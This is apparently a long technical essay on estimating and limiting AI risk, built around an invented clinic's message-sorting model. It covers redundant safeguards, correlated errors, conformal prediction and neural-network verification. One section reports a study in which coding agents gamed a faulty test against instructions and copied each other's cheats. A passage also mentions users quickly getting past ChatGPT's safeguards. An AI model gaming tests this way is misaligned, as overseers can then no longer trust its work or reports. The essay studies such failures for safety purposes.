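### Models that start from a known baseline

Touzet and colleagues, most of whom work at the research organisation SaferAI, find that published risk scenarios for AI tend to cover a single field, such as cyberattacks or biological weapons. Most attempts to estimate risk measure only what a model can do. The researchers argue that these measurements are inputs to a risk model, which should estimate the likelihood and amount of harm.

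Ziosi and colleagues describe two models from 2025 that go further. Rodriguez and colleagues look for the hardest steps in typical cyberattacks and estimate how much AI reduces attackers' costs at each one. Murray and colleagues divide an attack into a sequence of events and estimate each event first without AI. They then use test scores and other indicators to judge how AI changes the estimates, and combine the results statistically. Researchers have applied this method to nine kinds of cyber risk.

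A baseline without AI can make a risk estimate much less uncertain. Suppose criminals make 1,000 ransomware attempts a year against small firms in a region, 2% succeed, and each success costs €50,000. The yearly loss is €1 million. If experts think AI will multiply the attempts by between 1.2 and 3 and raise the success rate to at most 4%, the loss will be between €1.2 million and €6 million. This range spans only a factor of five because the experts have to estimate only the change. The method works only where somebody has counted the attacks, and the experts still have to judge how much an AI system with a given test score would help criminals outside a laboratory.

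Some harms have no such baseline. Ziosi and colleagues give the example of people losing control of an AI system, which has no relevant history. Discrimination and other violations of human rights are hard even to express as numbers. Ziosi and colleagues say expert estimates may be necessary where data are scarce, but find that researchers have hardly explored when to use them for the most advanced AI or how far to trust them.

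Their review says that specialists lack consensus on how to model risks with little historical data. It does not say they agree that the likelihoods are impossible to estimate, and two of its co-authors, Wisakanto and Murray, develop methods for estimating them. The review also lists unsolved problems in combining evidence from tests, incidents and everyday use, and in presenting the results without hiding their uncertainty.

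### Precautions that do not need a probability

People in an earthquake zone cannot prevent an earthquake, but they can build elsewhere or strengthen their houses. Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati (2025), in *Bridging the Gap Between AI and Reality*, use this example to divide risk into the hazard itself, the people and things exposed to it, and their vulnerability. They argue that all three are hard to estimate for general-purpose AI because its possible uses are open-ended.

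The clinic can still reduce the hazard, the exposure and the patients' vulnerability without knowing whether the chance of sabotage is 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. It could replace the online library with a fixed copy that a nurse has approved, which would remove most of the hazard. It could reduce exposure by letting the model sort only a tenth of the messages at first. To make patients less vulnerable, it could put a notice on the web form telling anyone with severe chest pain to call an ambulance.

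Gutfraind and Bier draw on a catalogue of more than 100 such strategies from engineering, medicine, finance and other fields. It has five groups:

- designs that tolerate surprises, such as safety margins and several layers of defence
- ways to detect trouble early and contain it
- systematic procedures for finding risks, such as checklists and fault trees without numbers
- defences against opponents who adapt, such as decoys and randomised checks
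- plans that unfold in stages, such as a series of prototypes

To narrow the list, Gutfraind and Bier ask how serious a failure would be, what resources are available, and whether anyone might attack the system. For a simple internal tool, sound design and access controls may be enough. A complex or valuable system may also justify staff training, automatic anomaly detection, and monitoring after release.

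In an earlier project, reviewers assessed the catalogue's strategies for a language-model system that gave false answers. They judged 15% of the strategies highly promising and new to the project, and the team had already considered or used another 31%. This suggests the catalogue can give experienced engineers new ideas, but the review measured opinions, not how many false answers the strategies prevented.

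A safety margin protects against errors in the estimates as well as unexpected events. Lift makers design lifts to carry more than the stated load, so they do not have to predict exactly how people will use them. If the clinic expects 32 messages a day in its urgent queue and is staffed to answer 50, it can handle an unforeseen wave of illness. For the most capable AI models, the European Union's code of practice requires a margin for later improvements in the model, weaknesses in the assessment, and safeguards that fail. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave this margin out when they decide whether a risk is acceptable.

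Being able to undo a change quickly limits how long a mistake can do harm. Suppose a faulty update makes the model miss half of the urgent messages the clinic receives, which number about eight each working day. If the staff took 25 working days to notice and restore the old version, 100 patients would wait and about two would suffer serious injuries. If they did so within a day, four patients would wait, and the expected number of serious injuries would be 0.08. Restoring the old version within one day instead of 25 therefore cuts the expected harm from this kind of update by 96%, however often such updates occur.

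Régis, Tiedrich and Bérubé describe a similar approach for governments in a guide they wrote with the support of Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They recommend making society more resilient by reducing its vulnerabilities, limiting how far harm can spread, and preserving the capacity to adapt as knowledge improves. For a health service, that could mean keeping telephone lines open, staggering updates across clinics, and making sure nurses can still sort messages by hand.

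The guide addresses what its supporters call an evidence dilemma, in which governments can either act on limited information or wait for conclusive data that may come too late to prevent harm. Resilience works well when people can recover and learn from a failure, but it helps much less when the harm would be permanent or reach everyone at once. Prevention matters more in those cases.

### Comparing options across possible futures

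Robust decision making is a more systematic way to choose between options when there are no agreed probabilities. Planners test each option against many plausible futures and look for one that performs acceptably in most of them. Ziosi and colleagues report that the method is widely used for climate and disaster risks but largely untested for the most advanced AI.

The clinic could compare three options by how many urgent messages each would leave in the routine queue overnight. In the invented figures below, nurses who sort by hand missort 1.5% of urgent messages. Nurses who skim the routine queue each afternoon catch half of the model's misses, and they discover a faulty update after five working days instead of 25.

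| Option | Normal year | Year with a new illness | Year with a faulty update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 20 | 41 | 118 |
| Model, with nurses skimming the routine queue | 10 | 21 | 20 |
| Nurses sort everything | 30 | 33 | 30 |

The model alone beats sorting by hand only in the normal year. Adding the daily skim gives the best result in all three years, so on this measure the clinic can choose it without knowing how likely each year is. The choice could change if the table left out an important future, such as one in which half the nurses were ill, or once the clinic considered what the skim costs.

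### Whether rough numbers are better than none

Critics object that invented numbers mislead people. Ziosi and colleagues warn that scores can hide uncertainty and seem more precise than they are, particularly when people use them to compare different kinds of risk or divide a budget. A manager who saw only the middle estimate for false guidance, 1 in 10,000, might think somebody had measured it.

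Wisakanto and colleagues try to prevent this by using broad bands and making assessors record their reasons. They favour breadth over precision, on the principle that "a mediocre answer to the right question" is often more useful than an excellent answer to the wrong one. Writing down the reasons lets others challenge them, but it doesn't make the estimate accurate.

Refusing to give a number does not avoid the judgment either. Suppose the daily skim takes 500 hours of nurses' time a year, and the same hours spent telephoning frail patients would prevent 0.5 serious injuries. In a normal year, the skim catches ten misses and so prevents only 0.2. In a year with a faulty update, it prevents 98 misses, or about 1.96 serious injuries. If *p* is the chance of a faulty update in a given year, and the new illness is left aside, the skim is the better use of time when:

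**0.2(1 − p) + 1.96p > 0.5**, which means *p* is more than about 17%.

A manager who chooses the skim to prevent injuries is acting as if the chance of a faulty update in a given year were above 17%, even if no one mentions a probability. The manager does not need a precise estimate, only a view on whether the chance is above that threshold. This supports the argument by Touzet and colleagues that scenarios without estimates cannot guide real trade-offs.

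The cost of a specified disaster is often easier to estimate than its likelihood, as with the clinic's faulty update. Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, notes that the US government has for years required insurers to price hypothetical terrorist attacks, and proposes the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. A cost estimate can show how much money or spare staff to hold in reserve, but not which of two disasters to prevent first.

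Touzet and colleagues compared nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarine operations, and found that all five combine firm guarantees against unacceptable events with probability estimates for other risks. They recommend the same combination for AI but acknowledge that firm guarantees are harder to give when nobody fully understands how a model works.

The clinic can decide based on how much staff time each precaution takes. A nurse could approve a fixed copy of the library in a few days, so the clinic should do that without trying to settle the experts' disagreement. The daily skim would take 500 hours a year, so the manager should write down the 17% and ask the supplier how often its past updates have gone badly wrong.

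## Limiting the harm that a wrong output can do

The clinic's system will mark some urgent messages as routine, whatever precautions the clinic takes. In fault-tolerant design, engineers arrange the rest of the system so that a wrong output seldom hurts anyone. This suits non-deterministic systems because nobody has to reproduce an error or find its cause. But another part of the system has to catch the error or make it harmless, and that part must not fail on the same messages as the model.

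### The hierarchy of controls

Safety engineers rank safeguards by how much they depend on people doing the right thing every time. Removing the hazard comes first, followed by engineered safeguards that work without anyone's attention, then warnings, then procedures and training. MIL-STD-882E, a US military standard, uses a similar order.

| Control | Example at the clinic | Weakness |
|---|---|---|
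| Remove the hazard | Messages from patients who left hospital in the past week go straight to a nurse | Protects only those patients |
| Engineer it out | A program moves any routine message containing "can't breathe" to the urgent queue | Overlooks other wordings |
| Warn | An alarm sounds at 4 p.m. if an urgent message is still unread | Does nothing for messages in the wrong queue |
| Rely on procedure | A nurse reads the routine queue every afternoon | The nurse may be tired, busy or too trusting |

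No single control is enough, so engineers combine them into layers of protection. In a chemical plant, a control system keeps the pressure in range. If the pressure still rises too high, an alarm alerts the operator, and if the operator does nothing, an automatic valve shuts off the supply. If that valve fails too, a relief valve and a containment wall limit the damage.

AI developers often call their safeguards "guardrails". The University of York's *New white paper* (2024), which announces a paper on the subject, questions whether this view is over-simplistic and looks to safety engineering for more specific controls, especially for general-purpose AI. The metaphor is misleading because a roadside barrier stands at the edge of the road and stops a car whatever the driver intended, while language has no such edge, so a filter has to classify each output and may misclassify it. People use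 the word for both a program that blocks an output and a prompt instruction telling the model to be careful. The instruction is a much weaker control because it relies on the model, which is the component that may fail.

### A simple checker and a safe state

The clinic could put an ordinary program between the model and the queues. The program would send a message to the urgent queue if the model did not return one of the two permitted labels within 30 seconds, or if the message contained a phrase such as "can't breathe" or a temperature above 40°C. The model's output may vary from run to run, but the program always handles the same message and label in the same way, so engineers can test it like any other software.

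The checker should be able to move a message from routine to urgent but never back. A mistake in its rules can then cause false alarms, but it can't make the system miss an urgent message that the model had caught. About 790 routine messages arrive each working day, and the staff have time for about 18 more messages a day in the urgent queue than the clinic expects. They could manage a rule that wrongly moved 2% of the routine messages, which would add about 16 a day, but not one that moved 3%, which would add about 24.

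A safe state is a condition in which a system can wait without endangering anyone. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes two examples from transport. On the Airbus A310, two separately written programs controlled the slats and flaps on the wings. If their outputs differed by more than a set amount, the system disconnected itself, because the crew had backup procedures for landing safely. Swedish State Railways ran two programs for signals near Gothenburg and turned the signals red whenever the programs disagreed.

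The clinic's urgent queue is a safe state for a single doubtful message, but not for a whole day's messages. If the model stopped working and the checker sent all 800 messages to the urgent queue, the staff could answer only 50, and the patients in danger would wait among the rest. The clinic needs another plan for an outage, such as calling in staff to sort messages by hand and asking patients to telephone.

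Some systems can also act cautiously without stopping. The National Academies give the example of a car whose cameras cannot identify an object 100 metres ahead. The car should slow down and move closer, which may give the cameras a better view. Traditional safety engineering tries to remove uncertainty, but the National Academies argue that a system with imperfect perception must also hedge against the uncertainty that remains. The clinic's system would do this with the third output suggested earlier, which marks messages that a nurse must sort by hand.

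### When the checker needs the same understanding

A checker works best when checking an answer is easier than producing it. If the clinic's system also drafted replies to patients, writing a good reply would require medical knowledge and tact, but a short program could compare any dose in it with a table of maximum doses, or confirm that a proposed appointment time was available.

There is no such shortcut for sorting messages. A checker has to understand the sentence "no rush, but the left side of my face has gone numb" to see that it is urgent, and that is the same task the model performs. The clinic can add "face" and "numb" to the list, but the next patient may write that their smile has gone crooked. A longer list also raises more false alarms.

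The clinic could use a second learned model as the checker, but that model would also make mistakes, as would a learned component that decides whether a car is within its limits of use. The checker can still be useful as long as it does not fail on the same messages as the first model.

### Safeguards that fail together

Suppose a nurse reads every routine message each afternoon, more carefully than in the quick skim considered earlier, and catches 90% of the model's misses. The checker's keyword rule catches 70%. If the model misses *N* urgent messages a year, the two safeguards catch shares *c₁* and *c₂* of them, and the safeguards fail independently, the number that get past both is:

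**N × (1 − c₁) × (1 − c₂)**

For the clinic, this is 20 × 0.1 × 0.3, or 0.6 misses a year. If one miss in 50 causes a serious injury, the clinic could expect one such injury about every 83 years.

Now suppose that a fifth of the 20 misses are common-cause failures, in which the patient's wording, such as "had a bit of a funny turn, probably nothing", defeats both safeguards. Those four get through every year. Of the other 16, 3% get through, or about 0.5. The total is about 4.5 misses a year, more than seven times the first estimate, with a serious injury about every 11 years.

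Improving how either safeguard handles ordinary wording would barely help. If the nurse caught 95% of the 16 instead of 90%, the yearly total would fall from 4.5 to 4.2. A safeguard that uses different information could do more. For example, the web form could include a box for patients to tick if they have chest pain, numbness or trouble breathing. If this exposed half of all the misses, regardless of wording, about 2.2 a year would remain.

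The result also depends on which misses the 90% and 70% describe. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of language models that judged the same claims. They express the chance that both are wrong as:

**P(both wrong) = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))**

Here *p₁* and *p₂* are the two error rates, and ρ is the correlation between the errors, which is zero if they are independent. The two safeguards can't both be wrong more often than the better one is. If the nurse catches 90% of all 20 misses, only two get past the nurse, so at most two can get past both safeguards.

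| What the clinic assumes | Misses a year that get past both |
|---|---|
| The rates apply to all misses, and the errors are independent | 0.6 |
| The rates apply to all misses, and the errors overlap as much as possible | 2.0 |
| The rates apply to four fifths of the misses, and the rest defeat both safeguards | 4.5 |

In the last row, the nurse catches only 72% of all the misses and the rule 56%, and ρ is about 0.45. A clinic that tests each safeguard separately on clearly worded messages could easily overlook this. It should instead test both on the same real misses, including the vague ones, and count how many neither catches.

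### Separately written programs

In N-version programming, several teams work separately to write the same program from one specification. All the programs run on each input, and the system uses the majority output. Software engineers once hoped that separate development would make the programs fail independently, which the method needs for high reliability.

Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They had 27 students at two universities each write a program to decide whether radar signals warranted launching an interceptor, and ran all the programs on a million random inputs. Every program was right more than 99% of the time, and six never failed. If the failures had been independent, two or more programs would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two inputs on which eight programs failed.

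The shared faults they had analysed by then affected programs from both universities, so a common teacher did not explain them. Some parts of the problem were harder than others. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one programmer forgot one of these cases. About half of the faults involved two or more programs.

Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had made inaccurate statements about it. They had concluded that redundancy may add less reliability than a calculation based on independence predicts, not that it was useless.

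*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of the students. It used 48 programs in three programming languages, written with models from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Voting in groups of three still reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131.

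Much of that gain came from outvoting one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all individual failures. Voting was less effective against shared mistakes. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through three points when the specification required the smallest circle that contains them. The worst groups of three programs still failed 419 times. Voting would likewise protect the clinic from one unusually poor model, but not from a phrase that most models misread.

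Experiments cannot confirm that programs fail independently when failure rates are very low, as Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. If two programs each fail once in 10,000 inputs and their failures are independent, they would fail together once in 100 million. By the rule of three, showing that the joint failure rate is that low would take about 300 million tests without a joint failure.

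### Different models, similar mistakes

The clinic might buy a second language model from another company and treat a message as urgent if either model flags it. If the second model also misses 1% of urgent messages, and its errors are independent of the first model's, the expected number of misses would fall from 20 to 0.2.

Different AI models are unlikely to make errors independently. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of questions with four possible answers, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

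Those models are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* found the same pattern in October 2026. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, while the best single model scored 90.5%. The weaker models in the vote probably explain part of the gap. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, so when the vote was wrong, some model had usually chosen the correct answer.

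Voting among models cannot recover a correct answer that none of them gave. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems, and no model solved 17 of them (5.2%). A statistical model based on correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%. Seventeen problems is a small sample, but the result suggests that checking models two at a time can underestimate how often a large group will fail together.

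Choosing models from different families helps less than one might expect. Gorbett and colleagues judged claims using simple classifiers applied to the models' internal activity. With one type of classifier, pairing different families reduced the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly. They also cite research in which a panel of nine leading models acting as judges provided about as much information as two independent votes.

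*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) also describes a model's provider and architecture as weak guides to whether it will fail independently of other models. One reason, according to *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), is that companies train on overlapping public text and sometimes build on the same base models. That paper recommends measuring the correlation between models' failures directly, and measuring it again whenever a model changes.

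The models' failures may overlap most on the inputs where a second check matters most. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) found that AI-written programs were more likely to fail together on edge cases, such as the largest input the rules allow. For the clinic, the equivalent is an oddly worded message that the first model has missed.

The clinic should therefore judge a second model by running it on the first model's past misses, not by its overall accuracy. If the second model catches eight of last year's 20 misses, it removes only 40% of the risk, even if it catches 99% of urgent messages overall.

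### Errors that spread between agents

Independent safeguards can stop being independent if they have access to each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one test was faulty. An honest agent could report the faulty test or submit correct code that failed it. The instructions forbade cheating, such as writing code that returned the wrong answer the test required, but cheating was the only way to pass.

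In networks of 256 agents, each agent saw the code that six neighbours had submitted in the previous round. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. This difference alone does not show that the agents influenced each other, because agents with similar problems may think of the same trick. Vaid's controlled experiments are stronger evidence. Adding one accepted cheat to the record of teammates' work raised GPT-4.1's cheating rate from 9% to 86%.

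Cheating sometimes spread even after a reviewer caught it. An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 34% of the agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. A checker at the clinic could likewise block a wrong output but leave it in shared notes that other agents use. Warnings from honest agents kept cheating in the networks at 12% after three rounds, compared with 30% without warnings.

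The effect varied with the model and the task. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. When the networks moved on to a second problem, no agent cheated. All the tasks involved programming, so the percentages don't show how models that sort messages would influence each other. The clinic can still easily avoid the danger by never showing the second model the first one's label or reasons.

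### How well people catch AI errors

The nurse's 90% is probably optimistic. In a 2025 study by Biro and colleagues, summarised in the PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients, four of which contained errors. According to the medical reference service epocrates, 13 to 15 of the doctors failed to deal adequately with the errors, and they sent 35% to 45% of the faulty drafts unedited. Yet 75% of the doctors considered the drafts safe. Medical Economics reports that all but one doctor sent at least one reply that contained an error.

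The study was a small simulation, and correcting a draft is a different task from finding an urgent message in a queue. But if the clinic's nurse caught only 30% of the misses, as these results might suggest, 4.2 a year would get past both safeguards instead of 0.6, even if the errors were independent.

Experience only partly protects people from being misled by a wrong output. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

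Wrong advice can also be worse than no advice. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which incorrect AI recommendations reduced their accuracy below normal. It reports that showing the AI's reasons does not consistently solve the problem and sometimes increases trust in wrong answers. A human reviewer who can see the AI's answer is therefore not an independent safeguard. At the clinic, a nurse who sees a message in the routine queue already knows what the model decided.

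Errors were also far more common in these experiments than they would be at the clinic, where the nurse would read nearly 10,000 routine messages for every miss, so staying alert is likely to be harder there. At 20 seconds a message, the reading would also take more than 1,000 hours a year. Review can use up the time that AI was meant to save. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and unnecessary details in AI-drafted replies gave doctors more editing to do.

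The clinic can measure how often its nurse catches urgent messages by adding an invented one to the routine queue each working day and revealing it afterwards if the nurse overlooks it. If the nurse caught 225 of 250 in a year, the catch rate for such messages would be 90%, give or take about four percentage points. Many of the invented messages should be vague or casual, or the test would repeat the mistake of measuring only easy cases. The invented messages would also give the nurse something to find more often than 20 times a year.

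The clinic should add the tick boxes before it pays for a second model or more hours of reading. They cost little, and the clinic can use them to ask patients directly about symptoms that the model, the keyword rule and the nurse would otherwise have to infer from the same few words.

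## Proving or bounding the behaviour of a learned component

Tick boxes, keyword rules and nurses catch some of the model's errors, but they give no mathematical guarantee about the model itself. A statistical guarantee limits how often the model errs on cases like those the clinic used to set it up. A deterministic guarantee rules out a stated error for every input in a defined set.

### Conformal prediction

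Conformal prediction replaces a model's single answer with a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability. The method dates from the early 2000s, according to *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026), and works with any model that can score its possible answers.

Suppose the clinic wants the set to contain the correct label 99% of the time. It takes 999 messages that the supplier did not use in training, and nurses label them. Each message gets a score of 1 minus the probability that the model gives to the correct label, so a high score means the model did badly. The clinic sorts the scores and picks one as the threshold. If *n* is the number of calibration messages and α the error target, the position of that score, counting from the smallest, is:

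**k = (n + 1)(1 − α)**, rounded up, which is 1,000 × 0.99 = 990.

For each new message, the system scores each label as if that label were correct, and outputs every label whose score is no higher than the threshold. If the threshold, which is the 990th smallest score, is 0.8, the system outputs every label to which the model gives a probability of at least 0.2.

| Model's probability for "urgent" | Labels that pass | What happens |
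|---|---|---|
| 0.97 | Urgent | The message joins the urgent queue |
| 0.35 | Urgent and routine | A nurse sorts it |
| 0.06 | Routine | The message joins the routine queue |

The 99% figure comes from counting. The new message and the 999 old ones give 1,000 scores. If the new score is equally likely to take any place in the order, it has a 990 in 1,000 chance of being among the smallest 990, in which case the correct label passes. This holds even if the model is inaccurate or its probabilities are unrealistic, although a poor model sends more messages to the nurse.

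It does require the new message to be exchangeable with the calibration messages, meaning that every order of the 1,000 messages is equally likely. Messages collected in winter are not exchangeable with those that arrive in summer. A new illness would also break the assumption, as it would for any measured rate. Updating the model makes the old scores useless too. Random outputs are not a problem as long as the system draws them the same way during calibration and in use.

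### An average can hide the dangerous cases

A 99% guarantee over all messages would still allow the system to miss every urgent one. The clinic should therefore calibrate on 999 urgent messages, the number it receives in six months. The system would then reject the label "urgent" for at most 1% of urgent messages, on average across possible calibration samples and new messages. With one particular sample of 999, the true rate would probably lie between 0.5% and 1.7%.

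A 1% limit is no better than the model's present miss rate. The clinic could halve the limit by using the 995th smallest score. If 5% of routine messages were then also labelled possibly urgent, a nurse would have up to 40 doubtful messages to sort each working day, which would take about 13 minutes at 20 seconds each. The guarantee applies only to the labels that reach the nurse, so it doesn't cover the nurse's decisions.

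A 1% limit on urgent messages has the same problem, because it would allow 20 misses a year, and these could include half of the year's 40 possible strokes. A separate 1% limit for strokes needs at least 99 labelled examples, because with fewer, the formula gives a rank beyond the end of the list of scores. At 40 a year, the clinic would need two and a half years to collect them.

Conformal risk control lets the clinic weight errors by their seriousness. It could assign a loss of 1 to a missed stroke and 0.2 to any other missed urgent message, then start from a very cautious threshold and relax it for as long as:

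**(total loss in calibration + B) / (n + 1) ≤ limit on the average loss**

*B* is the largest possible loss for one message. With 999 urgent messages, *B* = 1 and a limit of 0.005, the calibration losses can total at most 4, which allows two missed strokes and ten other misses. The method needs exchangeable cases and a loss that never rises as the system becomes more cautious.

### Language models that answer or abstain

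A model that writes replies has no short list of labels to choose from. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) applied conformal prediction to the choice of the next token. A standard version produced sets with an average of 847 candidates, too many to be useful. An improved version reduced the average to 4.3, and its sets contained the actual next token 89.7% of the time. This coverage doesn't show that a whole reply is correct, because a reply made up of likely words can still give the wrong dose.

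Whole answers are harder because many wordings can be correct. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) describes another limit, which applies to methods that choose among answers the model has generated. If the model generates no correct answer for 8% of the calibration questions, no threshold can select a correct one for 95% of them. Some researchers relax the definition of a correct answer, but the looser definition may admit incomplete or misleading replies. Mohri and Hashimoto's *Conformal Factuality* (2024) instead makes a claim less specific until it meets the target. For example, "The clinic opens at 8.30 on Saturday" might become "The clinic opens on Saturday morning".

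The model can also abstain and pass the question to a person. Some methods limit the probability that the model both answers and is wrong. A model that answered 10% of questions and got half of those wrong would meet a 5% limit, although patients could not trust its answers. A stricter guarantee limits the share of errors among the answers the model gives.

*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) offers a guarantee of the stricter kind. Its method gives each answer in a labelled sample an uncertainty score and tries a series of thresholds. For each threshold, it counts the errors among the accepted answers and calculates an upper confidence bound on the error rate. It then picks the most permissive threshold whose bound is below the target, or reports that the target cannot be met. In tests with seven language models,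 the method controlled the error rate while still letting the models answer many of the questions.

Suppose the clinic's system drafted replies, and ten of 2,000 accepted drafts were wrong. Hoeffding's bound, the simpler of the two in the paper, would put the error rate below 3.2%, while the exact binomial bound would put it below 0.85%. Trying 20 thresholds makes a good result by chance more likely, so each bound has to allow for this, which raises the exact one to about 1.1%. Dong and Shinnou include this correction in their theorem but leave it out of their printed algorithm, which also tries every observed score instead of a list fixed beforehand. A supplier who copied the algorithm would not have the theorem's guarantee.

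### Proofs that cover every input in a region

Formal verification proves mathematically that a program has a stated property. For a neural network, the property usually has the form "if the input lies in this region, the output lies in that one".

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. It has one input *x* between 0 and 1, and two neurons that output 0 whenever their sum is negative:

**a = max(0, 2x − 1), b = max(0, 1 − x), output y = a + b**

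An engineer wants to prove that *y* never exceeds 1.5. Each neuron can reach 1, so a quick upper bound on *y* is 2, which is too high to prove this. The verifier then splits the range at *x* = 0.5, where the first neuron switches on. Below that point *a* is 0, so *y* is 1 − *x*, which is at most 1. Above it, *y* is (2*x* − 1) + (1 − *x*), which simplifies to *x* and is again at most 1. The two cases cover every possible input, so they prove that *y* stays below 1.5, whereas a million tests would leave all other inputs unchecked.

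The quick bound raised a false alarm, since the network never outputs more than 1. Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) explain in *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* that all fast methods of this kind can do this. These methods prove a network safe if the whole estimated range of outputs is safe, but the estimate may include unsafe outputs that the network never produces. Splitting into cases removes false alarms, but the number of cases can double with each neuron.

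The best-known early example is ACAS Xu, a system that helps drones avoid collisions. Experimental networks for it take five numbers describing the distance, directions and speeds of two aircraft, and choose between five instructions, from "clear of conflict" to a strong turn. The network should never, for example, choose "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is close, directly ahead and approaching. Researchers published proofs about these networks in 2017. The problem suits verification because a few ranges of numbers define the dangerous situation exactly.

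### What verifiers could handle in 2026

An annual contest indicates the state of the art in neural network verification. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists networks with about a hundred to 138 million parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

| Network | Parameters | Property to prove or refute |
|---|---|---|
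| Controller for a simulated drone | 275 | The drone's motion is stable from any state in a given range |
| Collision avoidance (ACAS Xu) | 13,000 | The advice is safe in a given range of encounters |
| Small image classifiers of the transformer type | 68,000 to 76,000 | The label stays the same if every pixel changes slightly |
| Estimator of an aircraft part's remaining life | 60,000 to 262,000 | The estimate stays in the expected range for given sensor readings |
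| Large image classifier (VGG-16) | 138 million | The label stays the same if one or more pixels change slightly |

The winning program settled 3,164 (94%) of the 3,373 cases in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. This is not a general success rate, because the competing teams vote on which problems go into that track. Verifiers can also be wrong. The organisers recorded one incorrect result or missing counterexample for the winner and 955 for another entrant. They hope eventually to require proofs that a separate program can check.

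A property proved for the drone or the aircraft can cover a range of situations, but each proof for an image classifier covers only one picture and its close variations. Networks that are easier to verify tend to be less accurate. One network in the contest classified 83.5% of a set of small test pictures correctly, but the verifier could prove for only 66% of them that tiny changes to the pixels would not alter the answer. When the permitted changes were four times as large, a similar network classified 57% correctly, and the verifier could prove this for 35%.

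Verification is further off for language models. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers, the type of network behind these models, as "at a very early stage". They tested ten small models that judge whether a text is positive or negative. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certified the workings of single layers in GPT-2, an old model with 124 million parameters, but not the text it produces.

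Besides size, another difficulty is specifying the inputs that a proof must cover. Liu and colleagues define a region of inputs by letting the numbers that represent a word move a short distance, which may cover some synonyms. The clinic needs to cover every way in which a patient might describe a stroke, and nobody can define that set as ranges of numbers. The clinic could get a useful proof about a small network that used only the patient's age, temperature and ticked boxes. For example, a verifier could check that a higher temperature never lowers the urgency the network assigns to a message.

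A proof is still possible when the system samples its output, because the random draw comes after the network has calculated its scores. If a verifier proved that "urgent" has a probability of at least 0.999 throughout a region, the system would miss at most one in 1,000 messages there. Rounding is harder to handle, because many verifiers reason about exact arithmetic while the running network rounds its results. Ladner and colleagues fixed the software version used to check counterexamples, because a counterexample very close to a limit can be valid on one system and invalid on another. A proof with a margin larger than any rounding error avoids the problem.

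### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) propose verifying an AI system's effects on the world as well as its network's calculations. They argue that tests can miss serious failures, citing how users got around ChatGPT's safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of evaluation beforehand. In their approach, a world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of harm, that anyone can check.

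Suppose a learned controller ran the clinic's vaccine fridge, which must stay between 2°C and 8°C. The world model could be that the temperature rises by 0.1 to 0.3 degrees a minute with the cooling off and falls by 0.2 to 0.5 degrees with it on. Every minute, a simple program switches the cooling on at 7°C or above and off at 3°C or below, and lets the learned controller choose in between. If the fridge starts between 3°C and 7°C, its temperature provably stays between 2.5°C and 7.3°C, whatever the controller chooses.

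The world model can predict a range of temperatures rather than an exact one, as long as the range is wide enough to include whatever happens. Dalrymple and colleagues call this a conservative over-approximation. If the range only covers a fridge with its door shut, and somebody leaves the door open on a hot day so that the temperature rises by two degrees a minute, the vaccines could spoil before the next check even though the proof contains no mistake.

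### Is the world model good enough?

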